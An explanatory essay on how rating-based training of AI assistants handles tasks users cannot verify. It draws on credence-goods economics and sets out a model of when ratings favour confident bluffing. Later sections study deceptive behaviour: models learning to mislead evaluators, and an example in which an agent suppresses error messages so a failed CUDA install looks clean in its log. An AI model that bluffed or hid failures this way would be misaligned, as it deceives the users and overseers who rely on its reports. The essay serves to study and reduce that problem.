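# Sorting AI assistant tasks by whether users can verify the answer, and choosing what to train on

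## How assistants learn from ratings, and three kinds of goods

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language. It might explain a clause in a lease, repair a spreadsheet formula or suggest what to do about a rash. Its developers shape its answers partly with ratings. People record which answers they prefer, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Ratings can favour correct answers over wrong ones only where raters can tell the two apart, and how well they can do so varies greatly between requests. For example, anyone can hear whether a limerick rhymes, but few people can see that an answer misstates a tax rule.

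Economists studied the same difficulty among buyers long before assistants existed. They sort goods by whether a buyer can judge them before paying, only after use, or not even then. The same sorting applies to the tasks people give an assistant, and it helps a developer decide which tasks it can train on ratings and which need some other training signal (any measure of answer quality that training is meant to increase).

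### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first adjust a language model's parameters until it is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

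Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". They use ratings in a part of it called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI set the standard recipe for RLHF in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. In the first step, which uses no ratings, developers train the model to predict good answers to carefully chosen questions, token by token, until it reliably responds like an assistant.

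Then they collect verdicts. The model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices, across many requests and many raters, and use them to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, a score. To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

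P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the raters' choices. If raters choose A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. In practice raters see most pairs only once, so the reward model has to learn whatever features tend to go with winning. It then scores answers that no person has read.

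The last stage relies on the reward model's ability to score answers that no person has read. The assistant writes several answers to each of a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the assistant's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers may use a fixed set of comparisons or, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, keep collecting new ones while the assistant changes.

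The reward model only approximates what people want, and an assistant trained too hard against it drifts towards answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Lambert calls this over-optimisation. The usual precaution is a penalty that grows as the assistant's behaviour moves away from that of the model it started as. This limits how far training can go wrong, but it adds no information about which answers are correct. Leaving out the reward model doesn't help either. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut from 2023, does this by training the assistant directly on the comparisons, so it still learns from the same verdicts.

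Developers train models on ratings, instead of simply writing good answers for them to copy, mostly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is plausible for a poem or an apology to a neighbour. It is much less plausible for a diagnosis, since somebody who could not have produced the diagnosis may be unable to judge it.

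### Annotators, users and automatic checks

Ratings come from two groups of people. An annotator rating comes from someone a company pays to compare or grade answers under instructions. A user rating comes from someone using the product for their own purposes who taps a button such as a thumbs-up or a heart.

Annotators follow written instructions. Those that OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT, published in 2022, included pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. But telling annotators to reward truthful answers does not give them a way to establish which answers are true. Some rating tools let annotators declare a tie. Anthropic's early tool for its assistant Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so an annotator who could not tell which of two answers was right still had to rank one higher. Lambert describes a typical contract for this work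 as costing about $500,000, with much of the material from the first batches thrown away.

User ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people the assistant is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, emphasize the second advantage in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, arguing that expert annotators following guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They trained one reward model on users' heart reactions and a separate one on annotators' comparisons. Users attached a heart to only roughly 0.1% of the assistant's messages, most often in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing. For training, a message without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most people who leave no heart have expressed no opinion.

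A rating's format does not show which group it belongs to. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side and asks for a choice, just as an annotator would be asked to choose. An annotator has instructions and paid time, but is judging answers to somebody else's question and will never act on them. A user knows the situation behind the question and may well act on the answer, but usually chooses before doing so. Lambert lists it as an open question whether labels from paid work carry over to end users.

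Some training signals need no rater. A software test runs the assistant's code and compares the output with the expected output. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can check the final answer. A few lines of code can even check whether a response follows an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase". Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in late 2024 in their work on Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous soon afterwards with its model R1. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time for R1's reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Developers have since devoted a larger share of computing to post-training, and ratings are now one of its several components.

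A major advantage of an automatic check is that a confident tone cannot affect the result. However, code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test.

According to Lambert's lecture, developers train with correctness checks where there is a right answer and with preference ratings where there is none, such as when judging which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. This describes the two tools fairly, but it leaves out many questions people ask an assistant that have a right answer no program can look up or compute. Examples include whether a clause lets the landlord keep the deposit and whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answers to such questions can be plainly wrong, and when a developer trains on them with ratings, the result depends on what the rater is able to notice.

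### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished between the qualities of a product that consumers can evaluate before buying and those they can evaluate only afterwards. If the most important qualities can be evaluated before buying, the product is a search good. Clothes are the usual example, because a buyer can look at a coat, try it on, and learn most of what matters before paying. If the important qualities become clear only in use, the product is an experience good. A buyer can't taste a bottled wine before buying it, but can judge it after one evening.

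Three years later, *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which the buyer has to take on trust. It describes credence qualities as "expensive to judge even after purchase", as quoted in *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014). Its typical example is car repair. Whether a good belongs in this category therefore depends on the cost of checking it. A car owner could have a second mechanic inspect every repair, but hardly anyone does, and car repair remains a credence good for as long as that is true.

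*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey that put the scattered models of markets for credence goods into one framework, explains why a car repair can be hard to judge even though the owner can check whether the car starts. The buyer of a credence good does not know what they need. Suppose a small adjustment to the motor would fix a broken-down car, but the mechanic replaces the whole engine. The car runs either way, so the owner cannot tell that the cheaper repair would have done just as well.

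Dulleck and Kerschbamer separate three ways in which the service can go wrong. With undertreatment, the customer needs a major repair and gets a minor one. With overtreatment, the customer needs a minor repair and gets a major one. With overcharging, the customer needs a minor repair, gets it, and pays for a major one. In the simplest version of the model, the right repair always works, so the customer discovers undertreatment as soon as the car fails to start. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car works and the customer is satisfied, so the outcome doesn't reveal the problem.

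In other models from the same literature, the right treatment can fail, as it can in medicine. A patient may stay ill after the correct prescription, or recover after a useless one because the illness was passing anyway. So even when a treatment fails, the client can infer little about whether the expert chose well. The more the result depends on luck, the less the client can infer from it.

Economists differ in how they use the term "credence good". *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reserves it for cases like car repair, where buyers do not know what they need but do feel the benefit of what they get. Others apply it where buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins. Both situations arise with AI assistants. Someone asking which visa to apply for does not know what they need, while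 someone asking for a faithful summary of a 200-page report knows what they want but could verify it only by reading the report.

The category a product falls into also depends on the buyer. A patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, which removes much of the credence problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, but the study can't show how much of it is due to knowledge, because doctors' households may also differ from others in health and in their willingness to have surgery. Most products mix all three kinds of quality. In Lantzy and colleagues' example of a restaurant meal, the diner reads the price on the menu, discovers the taste by eating,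 and never learns whether the vegetables were organic.

### What a rating can report

A rating reflects what the rater could observe. A diner's five stars are good evidence of how the food tasted, but not of how the farmer grew it. Similarly, a user's thumbs-up can reflect an answer's tone, length and layout, and whether it addressed the question, but it reflects correctness only as far as the user could check it.

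People do, however, comment on things they cannot check. Lantzy and colleagues analysed 158 Yelp reviews, some of doctors and mechanics, others of hair stylists, masseuses and house cleaners. Reviews of the doctors and mechanics contained more about credence qualities, such as the provider's knowledge, and more unsupported claims. The sample was small and came from a single metropolitan area. In a follow-up experiment, readers found claims about credence qualities less believable than claims about experience qualities, so readers seem to make some allowance for what a reviewer could have known. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for whether the rater could judge the answers, so a choice between two medical answers by someone who knows no medicine has the same weight in the reward model as a doctor's.

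Economists have begun to describe AI services in these terms. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, March 2026), a theoretical model of competition between AI providers, assumes without measuring it that users can usually see the price, speed and interface quality, but that reliability and the risk of fabricated content often remain only partly visible even after use. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, a 2022 discussion paper by Biermann, Horton and Walter, comes closer to a measurement. In its experiment, 1,263 people did an estimation task with advice from an algorithm and could not verify how good the algorithm was. That result covers only one task. Users can check the answers to many other requests within seconds, such as whether a formula adds up a column correctly.

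## How to classify a task

Economists classify goods by whether a buyer can judge them before or after the purchase, because buyers pay first and find out later. For assistant tasks, the dividing point is when the user relies on the answer. Reading another answer takes almost no effort, and a bad one does harm only once somebody acts on it, for example by sending a letter, taking a tablet or filing a tax return. In a search task, the user can check the answer before relying on it. In an experience task, the user can judge the answer only after acting on it and seeing the result. In a credence task, the user cannot judge it even then.

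Four questions, taken in order, sort most requests:

1. What would count as a wrong answer?
2. Could this user notice the error on receipt, and how long would that take?
3. If not, will events reveal the error? How soon, and could the user trace the result back to the answer?
4. If not, could anyone establish the truth?

### Several ways to be wrong

The opening question matters even when its answer seems obvious, because most responses can go wrong in several ways, some much easier to see than others. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. The letter might be rude, fail to persuade the landlord, or rely on a law that doesn't apply. The tenant can judge the tone by reading the letter, and will know within weeks whether the landlord returned the deposit. But the tenant may never learn whether the legal argument was sound, because the landlord might pay without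 challenging it or refuse out of stubbornness.

The classification should apply to each attribute of an answer, such as tone or legal soundness, rather than to the whole task. A user who gives a letter a thumbs-up on the day it arrives is judging only its tone, but the rating applies to the whole letter. "Credence task" is still a useful term for a task in which the user can't judge the attribute that matters most.

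When a user might notice an error on receipt, the classification depends on how much effort noticing it takes, as it did for Darby and Karni's car repairs. Anyone could check every date in a history essay, but it might take an afternoon. A developer should estimate how many minutes the check would take and whether the people who send such requests would spend that long on it.

If users can't judge an answer by inspecting it, a later outcome can still show whether it was good, but only if the outcome arrives in time and can be traced to the answer. A developer needs to set a limit on the wait, because an outcome due in 2040 can't help to train a model this year. The second condition is often harder to meet. A job applicant who followed an assistant's advice on a CV and got no interview can't tell whether the advice was bad or the job had 300 other applicants.

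If the user can't verify the answer by inspecting it or by seeing what happens later, the remaining question is whether anyone else can yet. The developer can pay a pharmacist to rate answers that a pharmacist could check in two minutes. If nobody knows the answer, a better-qualified rater may only make a better-informed guess, and the developer has to wait for the outcome or find an indirect test.

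### Six requests

Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph they wrote and asks for a shorter version with the same meaning. The edit is wrong if it changes the meaning or reads badly. The user can check for both in a minute by comparing the two versions, so both are search attributes. Grammar is different for a user writing in a foreign language, who may have asked for the edit because they can't spot grammatical mistakes.

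*Code with tests.* A shop owner wants a program that removes duplicate entries from a customer list, and has tests with known correct results. The tests run in seconds, so the tested behaviour is a search attribute. If no test covers names with accents and the program merges two different customers, the owner will find out when one of them complains, and a programmer can probably trace the error to the faulty line. A security hole may stay hidden as long as nobody exploits it. If the assistant also wrote the tests, both they and the program may contain the same misunderstanding of what the owner wanted.

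*A travel plan.* The June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), a series of reports on how people use Claude, lists itineraries among the most common personal plans that people request. If a plan sends a family to a museum on a day it is closed, they can discover the error beforehand on the museum's website. If they don't look, they will discover it at the door and know that the plan was at fault. But they will never learn whether a different route would have given them a better holiday.

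A man on blood-pressure tablets asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The combination strains some patients' kidneys, so an unqualified yes could be a serious error. He can't tell from the answer whether it is wrong, and he may not notice afterwards, since early kidney damage causes few symptoms and he would have other explanations for feeling tired. A wrong no is just as hard to detect, because he would take something else and never find out that ibuprofen would have been fine. This is a credence task for him, though a pharmacist could settle the question quickly.

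A freelancer asks whether the rent on a spare room is deductible. The freelancer can't tell from the answer whether it is right, and an accepted return doesn't confirm it, because tax authorities examine only a small share of returns closely. An audit might expose a wrong deduction years later, but it won't draw attention to one that the freelancer was entitled to and never claimed. An accountant can usually say what the rule is, although some positions remain open until a court decides them. Many tax questions also arrive at once. In Anthropic's figures, tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

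*A long-range forecast.* A council planner asks whether a town will still need two secondary schools in 2045, and the assistant puts the chance at 70%. The planner can look up the birth figures cited in the answer, so they are a search attribute. Nobody can check the forecast itself today. Even in 2045, the outcome will be only weak evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Judging the assistant's forecasting would require comparing many of its forecasts with their outcomes.

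### Who is asking, and what is at stake

As with goods, the class depends on the person. A pharmacist who asks about ibuprofen can spot a wrong answer as soon as they read it. But a developer often knows little about who sent a request, so it has to classify the task by who typically asks. Those people may be less able to check the answer than the general public. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes users who told Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without one, they have a greater need for Claude's answer and fewer ways to check it.

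Stakes affect whether users check an answer. Suppose one answer in twenty is wrong, and a check always finds an error if there is one but takes ten minutes, which the user values at $5. If an error would cost $20, checking saves $1 on average, which is less than the check costs. If an error would cost $2,000, checking saves $100 on average. Users would therefore accept the answer unchecked in the first case and check it in the second. A developer can expect ratings from the low-stakes case to carry less information about correctness, even though users in both cases are equally able to check.

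High stakes can also rule out learning from the result. A cook can try a doubtful soup recipe and throw the soup away, but nobody should find out whether a dose is safe for an infant by giving it. For training purposes, a developer should therefore treat the dosing question like a credence task, even where the harm would be obvious afterwards.

### Tools that change a task's class

A task can also change class because somebody builds a better way to check it. In the most dramatic case so far, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that Alpöge had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at a line a second without stopping would take more than six months, and very few people could follow it. If the proof had existed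 only on paper, almost everyone, including most mathematicians, would have had to take it on trust.

But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. That evening, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules had compiled without errors and that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also reported that a kernel written independently of Lean's own had accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The kernels determined whether the proof passed, so Anthropic's AI was not marking its own work, even though Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled the code too.

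None of these people had to understand the argument, but they did have to know what the code proved. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof against four criteria. A machine can check three of them: that the code compiles, that it proves the intended formal statement, and that the proof checkers accept it. The fourth is that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which no proof checker can establish. If someone had defined a term wrongly, a flawless proof could have established a different and perhaps trivial theorem. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A non-specialist still has to take the statement on trust, but it is a few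 lines long and specialists can read it.

More ordinary tools work in a similar way. A set of tests lets a shop owner who can't read code see whether a program gives the right results, and a link beside each claim lets a reader check the source with a click instead of spending an hour in a library. In every case, someone must first write down what "correct" means, and the check is only as good as that description. If the tests omit accented names, a program can pass them and still mishandle those names, just as a valid proof of a badly stated theorem can fail to establish what was intended.

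Publishing an assistant's overall accuracy helps users choose an assistant. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose from a pool of ten AI systems of varying quality, and those who saw accuracy scores mostly avoided the poor systems. But a user who knows that an assistant is 90% accurate still can't tell which answers are wrong, so the score doesn't change how an individual answer is classified.

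Products can also make answers harder to check. Anthropic's June report found that a typical chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of conversation, while a typical Claude Code session with the same output contains a single human prompt. Unlike the chat user, who sees claims being added as the draft develops, the Claude Code user has to look for errors in a finished, polished piece and may not check it.

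### Other ways to rank tasks by ease of checking

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a related ranking that compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of producing one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

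This ratio describes the task alone, while the search, experience and credence classes also depend on who has the task. A user can check a short sum by redoing it, so it is a search task even though checking saves no effort. A proof that took ten years to find and takes an expert a week to check is very asymmetric, but that asymmetry doesn't help a user who isn't an expert. One of Wei's examples shows why attributes matter here. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but can't easily tell whether the site keeps private messages private.

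Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task easier to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely matches quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. User ratings are fast and can be collected in large numbers. But they don't closely match quality on a credence attribute, which users can't judge even after using the answer, and collecting more ratings doesn't fix that. As evidence for the law, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these are easy to verify. But Wei also observes that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check, but includes too few hard-to-check tasks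 to show how much worse it does on them.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put a price on checking. In their model of an economy full of AI agents, the cost of verifying a task is

cost to verify = w × t / S

where w is the wage of the expert who checks, t is the time until the truth about the outcome reveals itself, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The delay t runs from milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can anticipate a result without waiting for it. It also raises the wage. If an expert with twice the experience charges twice as much, the cost stays the same, and if the wage rises faster than that, better experts make checking dearer.

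A firm can afford to check a task if this cost is below a budget B, the most it would pay for safety. B plays the part that stakes play for an individual user. Combining this with whether AI does the task more cheaply than a person gives four zones:

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
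| A person is cheaper than AI | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

An assistant answers the ibuprofen question for almost nothing. When the person asking can't afford to have a professional check the answer, the question belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone.

Once a check becomes something a machine can measure, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues stop counting it as verification and treat it as work that AI can do. They are much warier of using one AI to check another, because both may miss the same errors, so that measured verification costs fall while errors get through. They assume a penalty for these correlated errors in their model but do not estimate its size.

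For choosing a training signal, the formula's weakness is that it combines waiting and expertise in one number. An answer that is hard to check because specialists are expensive can get the same score as one that is hard to check because the truth won't be known for 20 years. A developer can address the first difficulty by hiring specialists. The formula also depends on the truth eventually becoming known, which will probably never happen with the freelancer's unclaimed deduction.

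### How much use falls in each class

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes usage figures broken down by whether users can check the answers, so an estimate has to start from topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. The same three topics still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, although multimedia had grown to 7.8%.

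To turn the 2025 topics into classes, assume that users can judge writing on receipt, except for translation (4.5% of all messages), which many of them request because they can't read one of the two languages. The remaining 22% of messages include images, programming and personal conversation, and the figures give too little detail to place them. The result then depends on what users do with facts and advice:

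| Assumption | Search | Experience | Credence | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users look facts up, and advice proves itself in use | 45% | 28% | 5% | 22% |
| Users take facts on trust, and advice proves itself in use | 24% | 28% | 26% | 22% |
| Users take facts on trust and cannot trace results to advice | 24% | 0% | 54% | 22% |

The credence share ranges from a twentieth to more than half for the same set of requests. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since people look up some facts and not others, and they can tell whether a recipe worked once they eat the meal but may never learn whether career advice was good. Measuring detection rates, the shares of wrong answers that raters recognise as wrong, would narrow the range far more than dividing topics more finely. About half of all messages ask for guidance or information, which fits poorly with the suggestion by Catalini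 and colleagues that early adoption clustered where people can verify outputs in seconds. They give chat as an example, but verifying a chat answer often takes much longer than reading it.

In Anthropic's June 2026 figures, which classify conversations by what Claude produced, explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cast some doubt on the assumption that users can judge writing when they receive it. In the ChatGPT data, the largest part of writing was editing or critiquing text that the user supplied, so the user could easily compare the result with the original, but a report that Claude writes from scratch contains facts the user may never have seen.

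All these percentages count conversations equally regardless of stakes, so a limerick counts as much as a question about insulin. The trade site Captain Compliance, in *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, describes a Stanford study that tried to measure stakes. Among conversations with an actionable task, 12% were high-stakes, meaning the work could have substantial professional, legal, financial or personal consequences. In legal and financial guidance, the figure was nearly a quarter. Claude made these judgements from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that when Claude is asked to judge every conversation, it will give a judgement even where the text contains little evidence for one.

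## What training on ratings rewards when errors go unnoticed

Suppose a freelancer asks an assistant about an obscure tax relief, and the assistant's best guesses on such questions are right 30% of the time. It can bluff by stating its guess as fact, or admit that it isn't sure and suggest asking an accountant. The freelancer can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the bluff may well get the better rating, and training on such ratings would make bluffs more common. Simple arithmetic shows how well raters would have to detect errors to prevent this.

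### When bluffing pays

Let p be the probability that a confident answer is right and d the detection rate. Assume for now that the rater approves every right answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss. A confident answer then loses approval only if it is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, and the rater notices, which has probability d. Its expected approval is

1 − d(1 − p)

Let h be the share of raters who approve an admission of doubt. Bluffing earns more than admitting doubt when 1 − d(1 − p) is greater than h, or equivalently when

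d < (1 − h) / (1 − p)

For the tax question, the chance p that a guess is right is 0.3. If 60% of users approve an honest "I'm not sure", the threshold is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Bluffing therefore gets more approval than admitting uncertainty if users catch fewer than about 57% of the errors.

If a right answer counts as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an admission of doubt as 0, the bluff, which is right 30% of the time, has an average value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Unlike approval, this value doesn't depend on how well raters detect errors.

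| Detection rate | Approval of the bluff | Approval of admitting doubt | True value of the bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.60 | −0.4 |

Training makes the kind of response that earned more approval more likely, even if the assistant doesn't know any of these numbers or intend to mislead anyone.

Raters could compensate for missed errors by rating hedged answers more highly. On the same scale of values, a confident answer is worth giving when it is more than 50% likely to be right. For ratings to favor confident answers above that same threshold, h has to equal 1 − d/2, which is 0.5 if raters catch every error but 0.85 if they catch 30%. Raters have no particular reason to rate hedged answers that highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to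 hedged ones.

The model leaves out the possibility that raters reject right answers. If they reject one right answer in five, the threshold for the tax question falls from 0.57 to 0.49, because bluffs lose some approval too. The lower threshold is easier to meet, but a detection rate is informative only alongside the share of right answers that the same rater rejects. A rater who distrusts everything and rejects 60% of all answers, right or wrong, has a detection rate of 0.6, which is above the threshold. A bluff then earns only 0.4, but an answer that is certainly right also earns 0.4, so the assistant would learn to express doubt about things it knows.

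The model also leaves out partly right answers and degrees of hedging, and it assumes ratings are yes or no, although many raters compare two answers instead. Its most important simplification is using the same value of d for all errors.

### Noise and bias

Some rating errors are random noise, which averages out as a developer collects more ratings. If raters tap the wrong button one time in five, whether the answer is right or wrong, then right answers get 80% approval and wrong ones get 20%. A single rating may mislead, but the average over many ratings still puts right answers well ahead.

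Missed errors bias the ratings in one direction, so collecting more ratings doesn't correct for them. In the tax question with a detection rate of 0.3, the admission of doubt could come out ahead by chance if each response gets only ten ratings. With 1,000 ratings each, the measured approval rates will usually be within about three percentage points of 79% for the bluff and 60% for the admission of doubt. The developer can then be almost certain that raters prefer the bluff, and would be wrong only in taking that preference as evidence of correctness.

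Majority voting can make the bias worse. If nine raters each independently have a 30% chance of catching an error, a majority catches it only about 10% of the time. A developer could instead reject any answer that even one rater rejects. That would catch 96% of errors, but if each rater also rejects one right answer in five, it would throw out 87% of the right answers. Raters without tax training are also unlikely to be independent, since they lack the same knowledge and tend to miss the same errors.

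### How training finds the errors that raters miss

Suppose a developer tests its raters before training. Of the assistant's wrong answers, 70% contain blatant errors, which raters catch 90% of the time, and 30% contain plausible errors, which raters catch 20% of the time. The average detection rate is 0.69, above the threshold of 0.57, so the developer concludes that training won't reward bluffing.

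But an assistant that makes only plausible errors earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, far more than the 0.60 for admitting doubt. Training will reinforce this style of answer if the assistant produces it often enough. As plausible errors replace blatant ones, the average detection rate falls towards 0.2, even though the raters are as skilled as before. The detection rate depends on the answers as well as the rater, so a developer needs to measure it again after training. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had intended to train them to do so.

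Training would favour plausible errors even if the reward model predicted every rating perfectly, because raters approve those errors. This differs from over-optimisation, in which the assistant exploits mistakes in the reward model.

### Looking good and being good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general form of the problem that also covers assistants that carry out tasks on a computer. In its model, the assistant works in steps, and the return is the total value of the situations it brings about. The rater sees only observations, such as a log file, rather than the situations themselves, and estimates the return from a belief about what happened. When comparing two attempts, the rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these estimates in place of the true returns. Standard RLHF treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything.

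Lang and colleagues prove that when a given situation always produces the same observation, training on even unlimited comparisons leads to the behaviour that looks best to the rater, meaning the one with the highest estimated return. They also show that if observations are merely noisy and the rater interprets them rationally, the rater's choices contain enough information to recover the true return. The bias would also vanish if the rater knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it, because the estimates would then be right on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

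The difference between looking good and being good has two parts:

estimated return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

Each term is an average over everything the assistant does. Lang and colleagues use the two errors to define two failures, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the assistant increases the rater's overestimation and looks better as a result.
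- **Overjustification:** the assistant reduces the rater's underestimation, but achieves less.

The paper's main theorem is that if training selects behaviour that looks better than the truly best behaviour but is actually worse, at least one of these failures must be present. This follows from the equation. If the estimated return went up while the true return went down, overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen.

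In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both failures with childhood housework. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch makes the house look cleaner than it is, which is deceptive inflation. A child overjustifies by repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents will see it. The parents learn that the child is working, but the cleaning takes longer and interrupts their television. Emmons also explained that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the assistant, so it covers behavior learned by trial and error, as when a child finds that hiding dirt earns praise.

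One of the paper's examples has a threshold much like the one for bluffing. An assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point, and now has to install CUDA, software for running computations on the card. Success brings the total to 11 points and failure to −4. The assistant can add an option to its command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes hidden failures r points more than visible ones, so a hidden failure is worth −4 − r.

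When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1 point, or hid a failure. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability s, the estimated return is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4 − r) = 1 − s(5 + r)

A visible failure gets −4, so hiding the failure scores higher whenever s, the rater's probability that a silent log hides a failure, is below 5 / (5 + r). If r is 1, honest logging scores higher only when s is above 83%. If r is 5, s only has to be above 50%. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same with or without the option, so using it doesn't lower the assistant's rating.

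Raters who are too suspicious also reward the wrong behavior. In a companion example, the assistant installs a Python package whose default log is empty when the installation succeeds. A rater who thinks an empty log means the assistant skipped the job rewards it for printing a long, detailed log, even though the rater would rather not read one.

These are toy examples, and Lang and colleagues assume that raters calculate expected values, which real people don't do. They consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

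### Correcting for what raters believe

A developer who knew what raters believed could try to infer the raters' real goal from their ratings. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, but that more than one goal can fit the ratings even when the developer knows the raters' beliefs exactly.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the option that discards errors. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, the ratings depend only on the average of their values. The true values, 11 and 11, fit the ratings, but so would −9 for success without the option and 31 for success with it. A developer who inferred the second pair would train the assistant to discard error messages. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the set of changes to the goal that would leave every rating the same. If the only such changes add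 the same constant to every return, the ratings determine which behaviour is best, and small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal.

The researchers tested the correction on a simulated rater in four settings. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three settings, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the ratings left the goal ambiguous.

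Raters don't form beliefs about every detail of what an assistant did, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, describes them as forming beliefs about features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine how much the rater cares about every feature that matters, which makes the goal recoverable.

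Suppose a rater gives a working program 5 points and takes off 8 for any security hole they notice. If they never notice one, their ratings would be the same whether the penalty was 0, 8 or 800. If a few programs have holes obvious enough to notice, the developer can work out the penalty from those ratings and apply it to programs whose holes the rater missed.

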